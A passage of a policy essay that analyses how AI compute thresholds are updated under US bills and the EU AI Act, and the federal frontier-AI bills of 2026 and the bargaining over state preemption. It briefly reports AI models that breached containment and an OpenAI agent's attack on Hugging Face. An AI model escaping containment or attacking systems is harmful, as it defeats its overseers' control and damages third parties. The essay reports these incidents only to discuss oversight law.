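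Five senators from both parties proposed a similar federal adviser in December 2024. Under the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, the Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress "recommended changes, if any" to the definition at least every two years. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. Its instructions suited the worked example better than California's do, because the Secretary would have had to base the advice on what models could do to create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. A Secretary who found that ability in a model trained with 3.7 × 10^24 operations would have had good reason to recommend a lower threshold. But at this pace, the compute needed would fall ninefold in two years, and Congress would still have to act on any recommendation.

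### A proposal that needs Congress to agree

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give the agency a slightly larger role. The Secretary of Energy could write a rule with a new definition, but it would take effect only once "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law".

Passing a joint resolution takes the same steps as passing a statute. The bill provides no fast procedure for the vote, so a minority of senators could block the resolution by filibuster. The rule would take effect only if Congress approved it, whereas under the Congressional Review Act an agency's rule stands unless Congress rejects it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as a mechanism to keep the trigger "calibrated to reality". That seems optimistic,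 since the Secretary may never propose anything and Congress may never vote.

In the worked example, the Secretary could propose raising or lowering the number, or replacing it with a test of capability, because the clause covers the whole definition. The old figure would meanwhile stay in force with both of its faults. Officials would at least have to consider efficiency, because the bill requires the Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, updated every year, that accounts for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency". The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the threefold trend held that long, an ability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take about 4.6 × 10^22 by the end, and 11 models had each already used more than that by 2020.

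There is a decent argument for keeping this decision in Congress. The bill would ban a company from releasing a covered model unless it took part in government testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day. With penalties that severe, the choice of whom to cover is central to the law, and elected members have a better claim to make it than an energy official. The argument is weaker for a law that only requires companies to publish documents.

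### An official who can raise the number but not lower it

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated July 2026, would let an official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Under Section 3(f), the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the threshold, which starts at 10^26, and the amounts of revenue and AI spending that decide which developers owe the heavier duties. The section gives no power to reduce those amounts either.

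The criteria in the same section don't fit this limit well. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level "best calculated to ensure" that the definitions cover models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not. The factors to consider include "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". More efficient algorithms let developers reach a dangerous ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper and more common, which is sometimes a reason to raise it. In the worked example, an Under Secretary who was convinced that models at 3.7 × 10^24 presented a catastrophic risk could only ask Congress for a new law.

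The Under Secretary would have to review the figures at least every two years, decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the decision with its basis. An increase would need the usual public comments and could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final text. Such delays normally give companies time to prepare for new duties, but here the official could only make changes that release companies from duties. The delay would therefore postpone that relief, though it would also give the public and Congress half a year to object.

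The power to raise the compute figure adds little protection for small firms. The bill's main publishing duties apply only to a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous three years, so a start-up that crossed 10^26 on a modest budget would already be exempt from them. The drafters may have thought that covering too many companies was the more likely mistake, but nothing in section 3(f) corrects the error caused by efficiency.

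Section 3(f) also puts the law's durability at risk because it sets no upper limit on the threshold. A hostile official could try to raise the threshold above every existing model, leaving the statute in force but applying to no one. The Treasury did something similar with the Corporate Transparency Act. The FRONTIER Act would be harder to weaken this way because its criteria tie each threshold to catastrophic risk, and a court could strike down an increase made without reasons if someone injured by it sued.

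The bill does not make clear whether a later administration could undo such an increase. An agency that can issue a regulation can usually repeal it, which would bring the threshold back to 10^26. But a company could argue that repeal is a reduction, and that Congress allowed only increases. Congress could easily settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

A legislature that feared a hostile administration more than an overzealous one would reverse the clause. Officials could lower the threshold, perhaps to a floor written in the statute, and only the legislature could raise it. Officials might then lower it so far that it covered hundreds of harmless models, though the money conditions would reduce that risk. Either kind of one-way clause lets officials correct errors in one direction easily but leaves errors in the other to a legislature that may be slow to act.

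### The European Commission can move it either way

The European Union's AI Act has the most complete update clause. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary", by a delegated act, so that they "reflect the state of the art". A delegated act lets the Commission change details of a law without a new vote to pass it, although the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object. The clause lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons for an update, and it allows the Commission to raise or lower the thresholds.

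The Commission can also classify a single model as posing systemic risk without changing the compute threshold. Article 51(1)(b) allows this if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. In the worked example, it could therefore lower the threshold for everyone or classify the low-compute model alone. The second option avoids covering weaker models that used as much compute.

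On paper, then, the Act locks in neither error. But the threshold was still 10^25 in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces. By then governments and experts had been asking for a change for at least a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the news service MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the classification. In February 2026 LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two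 months later the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months.

Mistral, the leading French developer, has two models on the 2025 list, which Epoch estimates at about 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. If those estimates are right, raising the threshold to 3 × 10^25 would have exempted both, which may explain why the French government cared. No government seems to have pushed as hard for a lower threshold. Companies know what they would save if a higher threshold exempted them, but the people a lower threshold would protect don't know who they are. This difference probably matters more than the wording of the clause, and it would push officials towards raising the threshold even where the law also lets them lower it.

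The European Commission has begun to take advice on general-purpose models from its panel of scientists, appointed in June 2026. The panel contributed questions to the requests for information that the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel spent part of 23 November planning work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The list did not include a new compute threshold. The panel may be more useful for identifying individual models, the task for which a compute threshold is least suited.

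### Replacing the number with a test or a formula

Officials can avoid relying on an outdated compute threshold by measuring capability directly, as Trump's 2026 order does with its classified cyber benchmark. In the worked example, a model trained with 3.7 × 10^24 operations and one trained with 10^27 would each pass or fail based on what it could do.

It is hard to know which models to test. Someone has to decide that a cheap model from a little-known developer is worth examining, and that initial selection is difficult without a compute figure. The Commission's guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy" (as quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft), but the most suitable one at present. A test's pass mark will also need revising as attackers and defenders improve.

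A law could set the threshold by a formula that updates it without any official's involvement. For example, it could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. When Grok-3 was the largest model on Epoch's list, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25, and six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate would have been above it. This formula would keep the number of covered models small as training runs grew. But it would not account for efficiency gains, and it would make the problem in the worked example worse, because the threshold would rise while the compute needed for the ability fell. Developers would also have trouble predicting whether the law applied to them, since that would depend on what a rival had built.

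The designs compare as follows for the ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 and takes 3.7 × 10^24 in late 2026:

| Who can change the line | Can it come down to cover the cheap model? | Can it go up as ordinary models cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature alone | Only by a new law | Only by a new law |
| SB 53, yearly advice | Only by a new law, and the advice aims at the frontier | Only by a new law, which the advice may support |
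| S. 5616, advice every two years | Only by a new law, which the advice may support | Only by a new law |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | If Congress approves the agency's rule | If Congress approves the agency's rule |
| FRONTIER Act, section 3(f) | No | Yes, by regulation |
| EU AI Act | Yes, or the Commission can classify that model alone | Yes, by delegated act |
| Capability test | No need, if someone tests the model | No need |
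| Share of the largest run | No, the line moves away from it | Yes, automatically |

### Was the executive order more flexible?

Supporters of executive action can point out that Executive Order 14110 had a better update clause than most of these, because the Commerce Secretary could raise or lower the interim thresholds without a vote or public comments.

No replacement threshold seems to have taken effect during the order's 15 months. BIS proposed one revision, which kept 10^26 and never became final. When the five senators introduced S. 5616 in December 2024, they copied the order's original figures for both models and clusters. At a threefold yearly gain, the ability in the worked example needed only about 2.6 × 10^25 operations by the day the order was revoked.

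This is weak evidence of neglect. No known model had crossed 10^26 by then, so there were no known ordinary models to exempt, and the rule had lasted only 15 months. The Commission has had its power to revise for longer and had not used it by July 2026 either. Both cases suggest that keeping a threshold up to date takes more than the legal power to change it. An official also has to watch the right evidence and be willing to annoy the companies that a change would affect.

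Federal officials have been quick to abolish 10^26 thresholds, but they do not appear to have adjusted one. They abolished one when they ended Biden's order in January 2025 and another when they ended the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

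## What would a federal law add, and at what price?

The main argument for a federal law on frontier models is that companies and agencies will not spend heavily on safety to satisfy rules that the next president can revoke. A law could also go further than any order has, for example by fining a developer $1 million a day. But Congress takes years to pass one, may write early mistakes into it, and may displace state laws to win enough votes.

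### The commitment argument

The political scientist Terry Moe made the general argument in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), long before anyone applied it to AI. He argued that the winners of a policy fight know they may lose power at the next election, so they write detailed duties, deadlines and procedures into the law to make the policy hard for opponents to undo. Moe thought this made agencies work less well, because the same details also stop officials from doing their jobs properly.

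Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained in two articles, from 1987 and 1989, how procedure can protect a policy. Legislators cannot watch every decision an agency makes, but they can decide who receives notice of a decision, who may comment and who may sue. This gives lasting influence to the people they wanted to help. In *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995), Murray Horn argued that legislators choose institutions partly to reassure groups that a new law will last. No legislature can bind the next one, so a group values a law less if it expects a later majority to reverse it.

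For AI rules, the argument runs as follows:

1. Companies and agencies invest in safety capacity, such as secure test facilities and specialist staff, only if they expect to need it for long enough to repay the cost.
2. No president can bind the next, so an executive order cannot create that expectation.
3. A statute costs more to reverse than an order.
4. A statute will therefore bring more investment in safety than an order with the same content.

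Suppose a $50 million test facility would save a company $20 million a year in meeting a reporting rule. The facility would pay for itself in two and a half years, but Biden's order lasted just under 15 months, long enough to save about $25 million. A company that foresaw the revocation would not have built the facility and would have met the rule as cheaply as it could without it.

### Do the premises hold?

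Investors do respond to how long they expect a policy to last. American wind-power developers relied for years on a federal tax credit that Congress renewed for short periods. The credit was due to expire at the end of 2012, and developers installed about 13 gigawatts of capacity that year. They installed only about one gigawatt in 2013, although Congress renewed the credit on 2 January. Part of the drop came from developers rushing to finish projects before the deadline. But the credit was set by statute, and because it was renewed only for short periods, it did not give investors the confidence that a federal law is supposed to provide.

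AI developers also have reasons to invest in safety that do not depend on federal law. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first safety frameworks in February 2025, weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, because they had promised to at an international summit in Seoul the year before. They did this without a legal requirement, though the order had never required such frameworks, so its revocation gave nobody a direct reason to drop them.

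The frameworks lasted, but companies could rewrite them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its own to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company has good reason to want that option when no rule binds its competitors. A statute can remove that reason by binding every company at once, which seems a better argument for legislation than the one about repaying investments. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework, so their behaviour since then cannot show what they would do voluntarily.

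A president cannot bind successors, but neither can Congress, as Horn stressed. The difference in durability is one of degree. Lewis's estimates suggest that creating a federal agency by statute roughly halves its yearly risk of termination. It may also be much harder to reverse a law's text than to ignore it, as the Treasury showed when it stopped enforcing the company-ownership law. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast would probably answer that Congress should let people outside the administration enforce the law too.

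The commitment argument is strongest for companies that check AI developers' safety work, few of which exist yet. Developers need some safety staff whatever the law requires, but an independent checker barred from having ties to the AI industry has few customers unless a law creates them. Such a company has little reason to train a large staff for a market that the next administration could abolish. An auditor that a company hires under the White House accord cannot count on having that work in 2029, because the accord is "nonbinding", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

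### What the FRONTIER Act would supply

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed federal proposal. Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Trahan revised it in November, but the details here come from the July version.

The duties grow with a company's size. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model by the time it is released, and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier as well.

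**A definition of acceptable risk.** Neither Biden's order nor the state laws define how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The natural way to apply this is to compare expected values. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits a year and could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The benefits outweigh the risk if the yearly probability of the catastrophe is below

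$50 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 5%.

A model with a 4% yearly chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster would therefore pass. Aviation and nuclear regulators don't relax their limits for a more useful aircraft or reactor, but this definition would let a more profitable model be more dangerous. The benefits also go mostly to the developer and its customers, while the risk falls on everyone. The bill gives no formula, so a verifier could read the definition more strictly, and nobody can estimate the risks or the benefits with much accuracy. Still, if Congress adopted this wording, it would have made the political choice to use a cost-benefit test with no upper limit on risk.

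The test also has limited force. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill sets penalties for failing to hire a verifier, open the records or answer a report, but not for failing to reach the acceptable level. Unless the danger was imminent, a developer could receive a report that its safeguards were inadequate, describe its planned changes, publish a redacted copy and keep selling the model.

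A company that broke the main duties would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A developer that kept its framework secret for 100 days could owe $100 million. The maximum penalty for breaking Biden's reporting duty was a $10,000 fine or a year in prison.

**Licensed verifiers.** The bill would license companies as "independent verification organisations". To get a licence, a company would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods for government approval. Once hired, it could see unredacted records, and it would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would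 have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

A verifier could lose its licence if the models it had approved did not meet the acceptable level, which would give it a reason to be strict. But it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct, and the company it inspects would pay it. Credit-rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, and many of their top ratings proved far too generous.

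Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. Violating an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

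The bill's time limits might not have shortened the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, which ended within weeks. But the Commerce Department would have had to state the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and Anthropic could have challenged both. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Department could still cite other grounds, such as foreign access to American technology, and use the export statute again.

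Only Congress can give an agency a lasting budget. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026 that led to the FRONTIER Act, would have written CAISI into law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), it would have authorised $100 million a year, against a current appropriation of $15 million (the Associated Press later put the budget at $10 million), and let the centre pay experts above the usual civil-service scale. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, because an authorisation only permits funding. The summary of the FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. The act instead creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

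The bill would not restore the early warning that Biden's order was meant to provide. Large developers would have to register with the government and report regularly on risks from models they use internally, but neither requirement would cover planned training runs.

### Could a hostile administration switch it off?

The FRONTIER Act includes some of the protections that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast recommended. State attorneys general could sign up to receive incident reports and could sue developers for the same penalties as the federal government, so enforcement could continue even if the Justice Department stopped bringing cases. Redacted versions of the yearly audits would be public, so outsiders could see which developers had stopped publishing them. Most duties on large developers would start on fixed dates that officials could not change.

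But the July text leaves several ways to weaken the law without repealing it:

- The duty to hire a verifier starts one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one. The bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but none for granting a licence, so an Under Secretary who approved nobody would postpone the duty indefinitely.
- State attorneys general sign up "pursuant to the regulations" of the Under Secretary, who "may" write them. An Under Secretary who wrote none could argue that the states had no way in.
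- A federal lawsuit blocks state lawsuits over the same violations while it lasts. The Justice Department could sue a developer and settle for very little.

The Under Secretary would also have no independence, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint him and could presumably dismiss him. Congress could close the first two gaps by starting the verifier duty on a fixed date and letting the states sign up directly. The third gap is harder to close, because developers could fairly complain if two governments can fine them for the same act.

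### The cost of waiting

More than three years after Biden's order, Congress has passed no law on frontier models. Even a law passed soon would take effect slowly. If Trump signed the July version of the FRONTIER Act on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due 180 days later, on 28 December 2027. If the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier that day, the duty to hire one would begin a year later, on 28 December 2028, 23 days before the next president takes office.

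The most demanding part of the law would start about three weeks before an inauguration, leaving it as exposed to a new administration as the BIS reporting rule that Trump's officials abandoned. A licensing delay of more than about three weeks would push the start past the inauguration. Companies that remembered the postponements in Colorado and the European Union would have little reason to prepare.

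The SAFE AI Act, a more ambitious bill from three other House members, has the same weakness. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, praise it as the toughest proposal but call time its "biggest problem", because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. On the same assumption, those measures would begin on 1 January 2029. Eighteen months is a long time in AI. Claude Opus 4 was about the newest model on the market 18 months ago.

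Supporters can reply that the Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed. Congress could also set earlier deadlines for duties that need little preparation. The largest developers already publish safety frameworks in California, so they hardly need a year to do so under federal law. A verifier industry takes time to build, though, and an earlier deadline would probably mean worse verifiers.

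### Mistakes that are hard to correct

Some critics oppose any early action. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that governments should generally let people try new technologies and deal with harms as they appear. Legislators who act before they understand a technology are likely to regulate the wrong things, and their mistakes last longer when they are written into a statute.

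There is some evidence for this. The 1972 law that created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of Moe's cases, made the agency invite outsiders to draft its safety standards. The procedure was slow, and Congress took nine years to abolish it. In AI, the missing knowledge is mostly about measurement. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, points out that the blueprint's main requirements, including audits and severe-risk evaluations, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would face much the same problem.

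The standard reply, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that waiting can be an irreversible mistake too, because by the time a government understands a technology, industries may have grown up around it and changing it may be too expensive. This argument is stronger for AI than for most products, since a single failure could be very large, but it does not show that any particular bill is ready.

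The better defence of the FRONTIER Act is that it would leave much of the uncertain detail out of the statute, so officials could correct a bad test without going back to Congress. The Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. Verifiers would propose their own tests and explain how they would keep them current, and the government would have to revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods had become obsolete.

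Officials could not correct the definition of acceptable risk, because Congress would have written it into the Act. An Under Secretary who concluded that a 4% chance of disaster was intolerable could ask verifiers for better methods, but could not replace the cost-benefit test with a fixed limit. The argument that the bill leaves details flexible therefore does not apply to this definition, the most important sentence in the bill. Congress could address this by keeping the current definition as a minimum and letting officials set a stricter limit through public rulemaking.

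A sunset clause would also force Congress to reconsider the law, but it undermines the commitment that justified a statute. A verifier that expects its market to close in three years will invest much as the wind developers did. Congress also misses deadlines, as it did when most of the Defense Production Act lapsed in 2025. A required review doesn't make a rule expire, although the official in charge can review the rule and leave it unchanged. Reviews look like the better choice for safety duties. A sunset clause suits provisions whose main danger is lasting too long, such as a ban on state laws.

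### State laws as the price of passage

Most of the bargaining in 2026 has been about preemption. Its supporters want one set of rules for the whole country. Biometric Update reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed "one federal rulebook for AI". Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backs the FRONTIER Act, also argued against a "fifty-state" approach in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. State laws with different deadlines for incident reports do create some extra work.

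The other reason for preemption is political. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill displacing state AI laws. Trahan agreed and wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. Their June draft would have replaced the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the preemption would last only three years and that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

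By July the sponsors had narrowed the clause. The FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. States would have kept their general laws, child-protection laws and rules on how people use AI. The change persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group, to back the bill, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, had worried about the June draft but called the new one the strongest safety proposal so far, in a statement on Capitol Releases. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still displaced state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

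The clause was then dropped. Trahan's November revision, the SAFE AI Act and a Senate bill from Adam Schiff of California all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift". As a result, Obernolte has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

Preemption affects the durability of the rules as well as their strength. At present, a president who dislikes the state laws cannot end them himself. If a federal law displaced them, one administration could leave the whole country without enforcement by neglecting that law, and the states could not enforce their own laws instead. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law would reduce this risk, though less than it appears to if the Under Secretary controls how they sign up. The safest form of preemption would end automatically if federal officials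 missed their deadlines, but none of the proposals here seems to include that.

### Who wants what

The White House is the main obstacle to strict federal duties. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. The administration had sent Congress its own recommendations for a law in March. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups these with the administration's other efforts to remove rules it considers burdensome. The administration's position may have softened since the September accord, but it has not endorsed a binding bill.

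The largest developers say they want legislation. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in late 2026 for standards to keep people in control of AI. This support is probably partly self-interested, since a single federal law could replace several state laws and would bind rivals that have promised less. The industry is also divided. Opponents of the June draft included industry groups as well as civil society and labour organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

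Safety and consumer groups want more than disclosure. In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published in September, organisations including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that serves as a floor states can build on. The July FRONTIER Act meets only the request for audits. It sets minimum requirements for what a company's framework must cover but lets the company choose its own risk thresholds.

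State officials have mostly defended their power to legislate. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, and the Senate removed the freeze from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who co-sponsors the SAFE AI Act, says the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

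### Where Congress stands

Obernolte and Trahan wrote in June that AI policy can only be "built to last if it's written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). This political version of the commitment argument is plausible, but Maltzman and Shipan's findings on coalitions suggest the opposite.

Over the summer, an OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face made the subject more urgent. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 16 September, ten House members, three of them Republicans, urged House leaders to act. Saxena (2026) reported a day later in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

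The Senate looked closer to a deal for a while. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators from both parties to introduce a safety bill as early as mid-September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws. The draft Stan described was not among the three serious frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues counted by 4 December.

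| Bill | Who checks the models | Power to stop a model | Stronger state laws | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | Barred on transparency, audits and incident reports | Trahan (D), Obernolte (R) |
| FRONTIER Act, November | Independent verifiers | Government can block dangerous models | Allowed | Trahan (D), without Obernolte |
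| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Allowed | Jacobs and Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Approval needed before release | Allowed | Schiff (D) |

The SAFE AI Act differs most from the others. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), followed by a discussion draft. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The next administration could be tempted to weaken these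 limits, since CAISI's officials could relax them as easily as they had set them unless the final text required them to give reasons.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. In September he had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026) that only legislation could extend independent monitoring to every company. Licensing would make release depend on an official's decision, as it informally did in June, but the decision would be subject to a legal standard that could be disputed.

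None of these bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any unpassed bills will lapse. Democrats then take control of Congress, and the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes AI safety as one of their priorities. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would be in line to chair it. In October she released principles that include a federal role in testing models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

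The new majority will be able to bring these bills to a vote, but it will need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, and then either Trump's signature or two thirds of both houses to override his veto. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far. Trump wants a federal law to displace state AI rules, so he has little reason to sign one with strict duties and no preemption. If Democrats want a law before 2029, they may have to put preemption back into it.
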